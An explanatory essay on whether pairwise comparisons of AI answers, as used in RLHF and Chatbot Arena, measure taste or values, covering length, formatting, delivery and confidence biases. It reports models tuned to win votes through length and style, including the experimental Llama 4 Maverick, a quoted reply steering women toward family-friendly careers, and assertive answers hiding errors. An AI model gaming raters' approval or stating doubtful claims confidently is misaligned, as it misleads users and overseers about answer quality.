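# Do Pairwise Comparisons of AI Answers Measure Taste or Values?

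## What does a comparison between two AI answers record?

In a pairwise comparison, a person chooses the better of two AI answers to the same prompt. Companies collect large numbers of these choices to train chat models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and public leaderboards use them to rank finished models. The people choosing, called raters, may be paid contractors, survey participants or website visitors. Developers often describe the trained model as following human preferences, and sometimes as following human values. Critics answer that the choices mostly record taste, meaning that raters like long, tidy, confident or agreeable answers but might not defend that liking on reflection.

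*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) prints two replies to the question of which career path is best for a woman. The reply from LaMDA, a Google chat model of the time, is two sentences long. It says the answer depends on your interests, skills, hobbies and personality, and asks what you enjoy doing. The other reply, from a model that Anthropic had trained on human choices, fills a paragraph. It advises following your passion, but also looking for work that leaves room for raising a family, such as nursing, teaching or veterinary medicine. It also claims that mostly female industries are more supportive and less competitive, and it ends with encouragement.

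A rater who picks the longer reply may have wanted concrete suggestions rather than a question back, found the layout of the advice easier to follow, or liked the warmth. She may believe the claim about female industries, which is a matter of fact that can be checked. Or she may hold the moral view that a woman ought to plan her work around a family. Another rater might reject that view firmly enough to pick the two-sentence reply for that reason alone, and his click would look the same as that of someone who just prefers short answers.

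### What raters see, and under what instructions

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert notes that companies that pay people to rate AI answers rarely publish their written rules for raters. He adds that the full instructions OpenAI released in 2022 later disappeared from public view until he recovered a copy. The two well-documented cases both date from 2022, so current practice may differ a good deal.

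OpenAI wrote its own instructions for the people who compared answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors, partly based on a test of how well they spotted sensitive or harmful content. Each contractor saw a prompt that someone else had written, usually an OpenAI customer, and ranked between four and nine answers. The contractor had to infer what the customer wanted and could not see how the answer would be used. Researchers settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Few prompts raised moral questions openly; labellers tagged about 1% of the prompts used to train the reward model as requests for a moral judgment. Any influence the contractors' values had on the data therefore came mostly through how they judged answers to ordinary requests.

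The instructions also changed during the project. While contractors were rating answers for training, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two answers in opposite orders without changing her own views. The evaluation guide's rule of thumb for borderline cases was to ask which answer you would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help you. A rater can answer that question sincerely by saying what she would like to get, without consulting any principle.

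Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts, chatted with the model, and at each turn chose the "more helpful and honest" of two replies. Bai and colleagues largely left the meaning of those words to the raters' intuitions. In a longer guidance page, though, they told raters that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, and should help as a friend or an expert would, with empathy for someone in personal difficulty and a concise reply for someone with a practical question. They also warned raters about invented facts, statistics and web links. They still did not expect raters to do much fact-checking, and they report that raters often preferred replies with links that did not work.

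Part of the explanation may be that workers had a reason to hurry. Most of the comparisons came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were paid per task, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured quicker conversations. They also chose their regular workers by spot-checking their writing, on the theory that good writers would be good judges, and did not screen them for the quality of their choices. When they later checked a sample of choices, their own researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. At OpenAI, which used a screening test and a chat room, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The two figures come from different sorts of people judging different material, so the gap between them proves little. In both cases, though, another careful person might have made many of the choices the other way.

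The guidance on manner complicates the critics' charge. If the instructions call for friendliness, a rater who votes for the friendlier reply may be doing her job. Ouyang and colleagues similarly concede that their labels reflect the instructions, the setting of a paid job, and the people who gave the instructions, as well as the labellers' own preferences.

Chatbot Arena, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), collects votes from the public without grading instructions. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes on which is better before seeing the models' names. The designers thought it too difficult to hold so many strangers to one rubric, so they let each voter decide what "better" means. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The average answer was 269 tokens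 (word fragments) long, and most conversations ended after a single exchange. By the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared in 2025, the number of votes had passed three million. These voters have an advantage over OpenAI's contractors because they wrote the question and know what they wanted from it. However, their reward is free use of the models, and the site does not ask them to check an answer before voting.

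What a comparison records also depends on the options raters are given. Visitors to the Arena can also vote for a tie or declare both answers bad. Anthropic's eight-point scale had no neutral middle, so raters who found two replies equally good or bad had to press a button near the centre. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed over that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Voters became harder to satisfy but kept picking the same winners. A choice between two answers therefore records which one the voter prefers, but not whether either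 meets the voter's standard. A rater who finds both career replies objectionable can report that only if the interface has a button for it.

### From choices to a trained model

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe typical preference data as a list of triplets, each containing only a prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer. Anthropic's raters also indicated how strongly they preferred the winner. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

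Developers then need a way to get from wins and losses to scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that assumes every answer has a hidden score $r$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If answer A scores 1.4 and answer B scores 1.0, the gap is 0.4. Since exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, the probability that A is preferred is 1/1.67, or about 60%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 7.4 and 7.0 would also give 60%, and a reader cannot tell from that figure whether both answers are excellent or both are dreadful.

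The Arena fits one such score to each model and ranks the models by it. RLHF needs a score for each answer, including answers no rater has seen, so developers train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues broke each contractor's ranking into pairs, so that four answers gave six pairs and nine answers gave 36. For each pair, the error was the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the contractor's choice. The error is 0.51 when that probability is 60% and 0.11 when it is 90%. Training adjusts the network until the average error is small.

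The last step uses the reward model in place of the raters. The chat model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the chat model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty keeps the chat model from drifting too far from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Whatever the contractors cared about could affect the chat model at this stage only through the reward model's score.

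### One number, many reasons

If 100 raters compare the two career replies and 60 choose the longer one, the formula gives a gap equal to the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. The gap would be the same whatever the raters' reasons. The 60 may have liked the fuller layout. They may believe that women should put family first, while the other 40 believe the opposite. Or all 100 may have been torn, each with a 60% chance of picking the longer reply.

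A comparison also doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer. If 95 raters out of 100 faintly prefer one layout to another, the reward gap is the logarithm of 95/5, about 2.9. If 60 out of 100 prefer an answer out of deep moral conviction, the gap is only 0.41. A mild preference that nearly everyone shares therefore produces a much larger reward gap than a conviction that divides people, and the chat model will learn it more thoroughly.

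The data also doesn't have to fit the formula. Imagine three replies to the career question, where most raters prefer A to B for its brevity, B to C for its warmth, and C to A for its moral stance. No set of scores can reproduce that circle, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases the standard training method finds the closest approximation that scores allow, giving the most weight to the pairs that raters compared most often. If each preference in the circle is a 60–40 split and raters see each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, so the scores record none of the three preferences.

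The scores can still predict raters' choices well. Bai and colleagues checked how often raters chose the higher-scoring reply at different score gaps, and for models trained only on helpfulness data, the results closely followed the Bradley-Terry curve. But accurately predicting which reply raters will choose doesn't explain why they choose it. Lambert lists the factors that a score compresses into one number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface they use.

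Researchers can sometimes recover the reasons behind raters' choices. A single comparison cannot separate layout from moral content, but the two vary somewhat independently across many thousands of comparisons, so a researcher can estimate how much each one affects the votes. An experimenter can do better by rewriting an answer so that only its style changes. Neither method can show the rater's own view, in particular whether she would stand by her choice if she knew what had swayed it.

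### Taste, value and second thoughts

The people who built these systems have not agreed on what the comparisons record. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". A month later, Bai and colleagues used the same kind of data and included the phrase "Alignment with Human Values" in a heading. Four working definitions help clarify the dispute.

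A taste is a liking that a person does not think needs reasons or binds anyone. Someone who enjoys bullet points does not usually think less of people who don't. A value is a standard that a person applies across cases, can give reasons for and would stand by on reflection, though philosophers disagree about what else a value requires. The rater who rejects the longer career reply because sex should not decide a person's work is acting on a value if he would also object to a reply that steered a man away from nursing. A momentary preference is what a person favours when asked, whether or not it lasts. Reflective endorsement means still approving of a judgment after thinking about it, learning relevant information or experiencing its results.

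Choosing by taste and choosing hastily are different faults, if they are faults. Someone can prefer short answers all her life, even after thinking hard about why, and the preference is still a taste. A person with firm values can skim the longer reply, miss the line about raising a family, and vote for advice she would have rejected had she read it properly. A preference about how an answer is written is also sometimes more than taste. For example, a teacher may believe, with reasons, that writers owe their readers plain language.

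The case against preference data therefore contains three claims that need separate evidence. One claim is that manner affects votes, meaning that length, formatting, confidence or agreeableness changes which answer wins even when the substance is no better. Testing it takes comparisons where the manner varies and the substance does not, or statistics that approximate such comparisons. Another claim is that votes are unreflective, meaning that raters would withdraw a good share of their choices after thinking, learning more or living with the results. Testing this requires going back to the same people, because voters who chose answers with bullet points might still want the bullet points after thinking it over.

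The claim that changing the rater pool fixes neither fault depends on most people sharing both. If nearly everyone leans towards the fuller-looking answer and decides quickly, a company can replace its contractors with a cross-section of the public and get much the same votes. Evidence that some groups are less swayed by an answer's style, or make choices they later endorse, would count against the claim. Even if the claim is true, a company could still address the faults with the same raters by giving them more time, supplying them with facts, or asking them a different question.

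## How much do length and formatting sway raters?

In the summer of 2024, Chatbot Arena's voters placed GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, level with much larger rivals, and placed Anthropic's Claude models lower than many users thought they deserved. LMSYS, the research group running the site, suspected that the look of the answers was part of the reason. Its August post *Does style matter?* describes a method, called style control, for estimating how much length and formatting add to a model's score and ranking the models without that addition.

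### Style control, step by step

The method adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. For every battle (one vote between two models' answers), LMSYS counts four things in each answer: its length in tokens, and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. It then turns each pair of counts into a relative difference. For length, this is

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

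Dividing by the sum makes a gap of 20 tokens count for less between long answers than between short ones. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a relative difference of about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. A further normalisation puts the four differences on a common scale, so that LMSYS can compare their weights. If $z_1$ to $z_4$ are the normalised differences, the probability that A wins is

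$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4))}$$

Each β is a model's score and each γ is the weight of one style difference. LMSYS fits all the scores and weights together, looking for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. It then ranks the models by β alone, which estimates how they would do if their answers never differed in length or formatting. These are some of the overall ranks before and after the change:

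| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

xAI's Grok-2-mini fell 12 places, and Claude 3 Opus rose six. The ranks exaggerate the change in scores, because models with statistically indistinguishable scores share a rank. Five models were tied for sixth place before the adjustment, so a modest drop in score could move any of them down many places. LMSYS's summary also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and it gained one place on hard prompts.

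Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models have equal scores and their answers have identical formatting, but model A's answer is one unit longer, A wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.249)), or 56%. Two extra units of length give 62%. One extra unit of lists, with length equal, gives just under 51%.

The unit here is a normalised relative difference in length, not a token or a percentage. LMSYS doesn't say how it normalises the difference, but the usual way is to divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies. If LMSYS did this, one unit is a typical gap in length between two Arena answers. With a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, a one-unit gap would make one answer nearly twice as long as the other. An edge of six votes in 100 won't decide many individual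 comparisons, but a model that always gives the longer answer gets that edge in every battle.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a similar leaderboard among users of its own chat application. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The two figures don't add up to 100% because some comparisons were ties. A gap of 2,000 tokens is more than seven times the length of the average Arena answer in early 2024. The figures are unadjusted, so some of the advantage may come from better models that happen to write more.

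When Scale AI adjusted for length, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from fifth to tenth. Adjusting for formatting instead lifted OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale AI noticed that o3 did not always format its answers, so voters often saw its plain text beside a rival's headings and bold type.

Style also leaves much of raters' choices unexplained. In a personal blog post, *chatbot arena analysis*, ascl1u tried to predict the winners of 98,000 Arena battles from 11 features such as word count, bullet points and reading level, without using the meaning of the text. The predictions scored 0.656 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Even that modest success isn't all due to style, since reading level and the number of code blocks depend partly on what an answer is about.

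### How the control has changed

In 2025, Arena, as the project is now called, added emoji and tone to its style features. It had a Google model sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena says this is probably because some visitors type prompts such as "Roast me" and reward the chatbot that goes along with it. In those battles, a control that treats tone as style removes credit for doing what the visitor asked.

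In August 2025, Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula because it had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Arena did not publish the direction of the difference, so it is unclear whether people value length more or less in search answers. Still, the style weights from ordinary chat don't describe a fixed human preference that holds across tasks.

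In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes showed two new biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. An answer's position on the screen is unrelated to its content, so the bias towards the left is a clear case of presentation affecting votes, although Arena does not give its size.

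The public data still include a style-controlled ranking for text. In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that the ranking was missing a Gemini model from 2026, and a maintainer then added the model by hand.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but the version on the Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, differed from the one the public could download. After users complained, Arena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site, and tightened its rules for companies.

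When Arena later controlled for formatting, emoji and tone together, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 were among the models that dropped, while Claude 3.7 rose. So some of Maverick's score came from features of that kind. It isn't clear from this how much, or exactly what Meta had changed, and a company that tunes a model for votes will pick up whatever earns them, including better content. But Arena's original control, from August 2024, didn't include emoji or tone, so a company that relied on them could have kept its advantage until Arena measured them. The same is true of any feature the formula still leaves out.

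### How training enlarges a slight tilt

A leaderboard only adds up votes, but RLHF trains a model to produce answers that would win them, which can turn a weak tendency in the data into a strong one in the model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced this effect through each stage of training, using models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. One of its datasets, WebGPT, held about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the rater's choice 55.7% of the time.

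The scores of the reward model trained on these choices tracked length much more closely. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean score rose in exact step with length. Yet the reward model predicted the human choice in only 61.5% of the pairs held back for testing. After the reinforcement stage, the chat model's average answer had grown from 100 tokens to 230.

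Singhal and colleagues tested what had raised the reward by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the answers in each band before and after training. If training had improved the content, answers of the same length should have scored higher than before, but they barely did. Only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than longer answers. That figure is unreliable because the old and new answers overlapped little in length, but a more restrained training run, with more overlap, still gave only 15%. The share was higher in the other two datasets, at 27% for dialogues with machine-generated preferences and 53% for technical questions where upvotes stood in for comparisons.

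The reward model seems to exaggerate raters' preference for length because length is easy to learn. For most pairs, its scores for the two answers stayed close together throughout training. When it learned to score the winner much higher, the winner was usually the longer answer. Its most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer had won. People choose answers for reasons that vary from case to case, but length is a simple pattern in many of those choices. When Singhal and colleagues evened out the lengths of winners and losers in the WebGPT data, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

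They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges (OpenAI models standing in for people) preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from standard training. This is a striking result about reward models of that period, but it can't establish that human readers would have judged the answers the same way.

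Later work found signs of the same pattern in publicly released models. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo, instead of a person, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed rival. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difficulty of each instruction and the difference in length, then set the length term to zero to estimate the result for answers of equal length. The models that fell most in rank were open models trained with RLHF, as one would expect if their developers had tuned them to a judge that favored long answers.

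The adjusted ranking also agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena's. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Arena did not yet adjust for length, so its ranking reflected the raw votes of human visitors. If removing the automatic judge's preference for length brings its ranking closer to those votes, people probably favored length less than GPT-4 Turbo did.

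*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports a similar result for Anthropic's public set of about 169,000 comparisons, which grew out of the project Bai and colleagues described. The chosen texts were on average 16 characters longer than the rejected ones, or just under three words, and in most pairs the difference was close to zero. Adding length to a reward model's inputs improved its predictions less than adding either a toxicity score or a measure of how closely the reply matched the prompt.

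That finding doesn't show that raters are indifferent to length. If most pairs are nearly equal in length, raters had few chances to show a preference for longer answers. The data also include requests for harmful material, where a brief refusal may be the better answer, and such cases would offset a preference for long answers elsewhere. The 16-character difference is itself hard to interpret. Oprea and Bâra report average lengths of 956 and 940 characters, but their sample rows contain entire conversations. If they measured those, the turns that both versions share inflate the averages, and 16 characters is a larger fraction of the reply itself. The WebGPT data also favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the trained model's answers more than doubled in length.

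### Do longer answers win because they contain more?

Sensible raters could produce all of these results, because a longer answer often has more information. The long reply about careers for women named occupations, while the short one asked a question back, so a rater who wanted suggestions had a reason other than length to prefer the long reply. LMSYS concedes this point about its own numbers. It gives the example of a reasoning problem, where writing out the steps makes the model's answer longer and also more likely to be right.

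Style control rules out one version of this objection. The formula gives every model its own score, so better models' tendency to write more cannot create the length weight by itself. The weight comes from how results shift when a model's answers are unusually long or short compared with its opponents'. But an answer may be unusually long because it contains more useful content than usual, or unusually short because the model refused to help.

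Dubois and colleagues had to guard against a deliberate form of this problem. A developer could truncate its model's answers to every question the model handled badly. Because the failures would then coincide with short answers, the adjustment would attribute them to length and restore the model's score. To prevent this, they slightly limited the length weight so that such failures would count against the model's own score first. The same error can occur without manipulation, when a model gives a thin answer because it lacks knowledge and the adjustment restores points it deserved to lose.

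The bias could also run the other way. A model that lacks the answer may ramble, and voters may mark it down for that. In that case, the weight of 0.249 would understate how much voters like length for its own sake, so the 56% figure isn't a safe upper limit on taste.

Experiments that deliberately vary length give better evidence. Dubois and colleagues gave the same GPT-4 model the same questions, asking it either to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information or to give as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. Controlling for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Differences in ability can't explain the original gap, because the model and questions were the same. But the instructions changed the content as well as the length, since a model asked for more detail usually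 includes more information.

Singhal and colleagues tested the effect of length separately from that kind of instruction. They drew eight answers from the same untuned model and kept the longest. It beat an ordinary answer from that model 48% of the time on WebGPT, 52% on the dialogues and 57% on the technical questions. Answers that were longer by chance therefore gained almost nothing on two of the three datasets.

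The two experiments suggest that the judges rewarded added detail more than added words. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different judges and picking the longest answer added only about 40 tokens on WebGPT. More importantly, all the judges were language models, so neither experiment shows what people would have chosen.

The effect of formatting would be easy to test properly. An experimenter could remove the headers, bold type and bullets from an answer, leave the words unchanged, and show each version to different voters. Length is harder to test because nobody can shorten an answer much without removing some of its content. An experimenter could pad an answer with restatements and see whether it wins more votes, or condense it carefully and see whether it wins fewer. In 2024 LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials on both length and markdown, the notation that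 chat windows turn into formatting. Arena's changelog since July 2025 lists new correction terms but no such trial.

### The same words, delivered differently

A natural experiment in France held the words fixed but varied how the text arrived on the screen. Compar:IA is a public site, developed within the French government, where visitors compare two unnamed models much as they do on the Arena. From March 2026, the site saved money by storing answers to repeated prompts. When a visitor typed a prompt that a model had already answered, the site chose at random whether to generate a new answer or replay an old one.

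The designers meant the replays to appear gradually, like fresh answers, but a fault cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer to the same set of prompts, so many visitors saw one answer appear all at once while the other was still being written.

In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that, with the prompt held constant, an answer was about 26 percentage points less likely to win a decisive vote if the site replayed it all at once than if the model wrote it afresh. Among 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of those votes when visitors watched it being written and 29% when it appeared all at once.

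The visitors did not know that they were judging delivery. In the labels they could attach to their votes, they described the replayed text as worse in substance. Although the wording was the same, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Arena's voters might likewise sincerely call a long answer more thorough even if that wasn't why they chose it. Asking voters for their reasons therefore can't settle whether longer answers win because they are better.

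The size of the effect is particular to this site and this fault. The ten most common prompts made up 62% of the answers eligible for the draw, and many were short questions such as the capital of France, where two good answers hardly differ and anything else on the screen can influence the vote more. Most chat services also stream nearly every answer, so few preference datasets will contain many comparisons of this sort. Still, the result shows that something outside the text can decide a large share of votes, which no correlation between length and winning could show.

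The voters' behaviour also may not reflect taste. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations and cannot choose between them. Voters may think more work went into an answer when they watch it being written, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace and skim a block that appears all at once. The penalty was 19 points when the two answers averaged under 300 characters and 48 points when they averaged over 1,500, which would fit skimming, although a finer test found no clear trend with length. If voters skimmed, they read one answer and only glanced at the other. They might well reverse their vote after reading both, so the vote would not reflect a lasting preference about AI answers.

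The same study gives a reason for caution about correlations between style and votes. Scale AI had found that answers with longer loading times won more votes, even after adjusting for length and formatting, and guessed that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought. Chen and colleagues could test this more directly because congestion on compar:IA slowed some answers for reasons unrelated to their content. Among answers that appeared gradually, the slower ones did not do detectably better, and the data ruled out a gain of more than about 1.4 points for each doubling of the wait. The two sites have different users, so Scale AI's voters may have liked waiting. But the correlation may equally have come from some unmeasured difference in the slower answers. The length weight on the Arena comes from the same kind of regression, so it could have the same problem.

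## Do raters reward confidence over accuracy?

Unlike a bulleted list, a confident tone gives the reader information. "The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud" and "I think it may be Ngerulmud" name the same city, but a person who said the second would be warning you to check. A rater who picks the first answer may have taken its firm wording as a sign that it was right, or may just like answers that get to the point.

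A rater who chooses a confident but false answer may have wanted the correct one and trusted the tone. In that case she made a mistake by her own standard and would presumably change her vote on learning the facts. But if she likes a confident tone whether or not the answer is correct, her vote expresses a taste, and the facts give her no reason to change it. Researchers can isolate the mistake by asking people whether an answer is correct instead of which answer is better, ideally while paying them for being right. A taste for confident answers can't justify a wrong judgment about whether an answer is correct.

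### Errors in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of people scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and irrelevance. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the request had said lowered it much less.

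Raters might not have cared about facts, or they might not have noticed the errors. In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affected what people noticed by adding an instruction before each prompt, hidden from the annotators. In one version, they told the model to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic. In another, they told it to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. They excluded refusals from the comparison because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

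| Instruction on tone | Answers with factual errors, by crowdworkers' count | By the researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors by the researchers' count and the fewest by the crowdworkers'. The instructions changed the content as well as the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be false. The gap between the two counts is therefore better evidence of tone's effect than either count alone. It was about 5 points for cautious answers and 22 for assertive ones. But the errors in assertive answers may have been harder to spot regardless of tone.

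The samples are also small. Hosking and colleagues used five instructions, including two that varied how complex the language was, so they checked about 60 answers for each instruction, and 24.6% of that is about 14 answers. They were testing their own hypothesis, and they concede that their checks weren't strictly unbiased.

Still, the crowdworkers were answering a question about facts, so when they missed an error, it was a mistake rather than a matter of taste. They had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But the job paid 60 pence per pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour, which suggests that workers typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

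The overall scores are harder to interpret. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues say they cannot tell which drives the other. The wording of their question adds to the difficulty. They asked a third group how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and good answers are usually more persuasive.

### Do raters dislike doubt?

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four existing preference datasets, including the WebGPT comparisons and Anthropic's public set, for emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" and hedges such as "I think" or "maybe". Raters did not favour emphasis. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, and in direct comparisons raters chose plain statements slightly more often than emphatic ones. The gap was larger for hedges, which appeared in 4.47% of chosen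 texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

Raters in these datasets seem to have marked down expressions of doubt, perhaps with good reason. In another part of the study, Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions and prompted them to express their confidence. The emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones only 32%. If the hedged answers in the preference data were also less accurate on average, a rater who cared only about accuracy would have rejected them more often too.

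The penalty was much larger in a public reward model whose training data included these datasets. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings means that a plain one would win more than 99% of comparisons. The raters' own preference was slight, so the reward model may have exaggerated it, as reward models of that period did with length. However, the replies it scored broke off before naming a city, unlike the texts that raters compared.

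Tests with complete answers have found a penalty for hedging in other reward models. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), every model tested gave higher scores to wrong answers stated directly than to wrong answers that expressed doubt. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. That second result is a fault in a system meant to reward correct answers, though it doesn't show how the people who produced the training data would have voted.

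### What people infer from a confident answer

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people use these phrases. Twenty-five Americans saw difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, and decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic and about as often when it was plain, but chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it contained a hedge. People seem to read a plain statement as being as confident as an emphatic one, which may be why raters don't need phrases like "I'm certain".

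In another version of the game, new players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking it up. For one group, the system stated five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds, and players relied on those answers 73% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, noting that players trusted 81% of confident answers when only 66% were right. But with 66% right, a player who knew nothing about the topic would have scored best by trusting every confident answer, so a reasonable inference from tone can still lead someone to approve a wrong answer.

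In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to read an explanation from an OpenAI or Google model and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. They varied the model's stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the explanation's length (long, short or only the statement of confidence). Participants' estimates rose with each step up in stated confidence and with length.

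Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, a participant would have assigned the correct one a higher probability 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only the statement of confidence, where guessing gives 50%. The models' internal probabilities would have favored the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched those probabilities, people judged more accurately which answers to believe. They had understood the wording correctly, but the models' ordinary explanations contained little information about which answers were doubtful.

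Newer models and other languages have given similar results. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to state their confidence in five languages. When GPT-4o used strong wording, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. For the smaller Llama model, the average across languages was 49%. Bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so readers apparently judge a hedge against what they expect from the language. If raters judge hedges the same way when they vote, the penalty for hedging isn't a fixed human taste.

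People accept fewer errors when hedges reliably mark them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants accepted 59% of an AI partner's incorrect turns when it didn't hedge. When the researchers added hedges to only those turns, acceptance fell to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns didn't clearly change. The model's own hedges were less reliable. Of the 42 turns it hedged, 13 were correct, and its hedges had no statistically clear effect on what people accepted.

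### Training models to win approval

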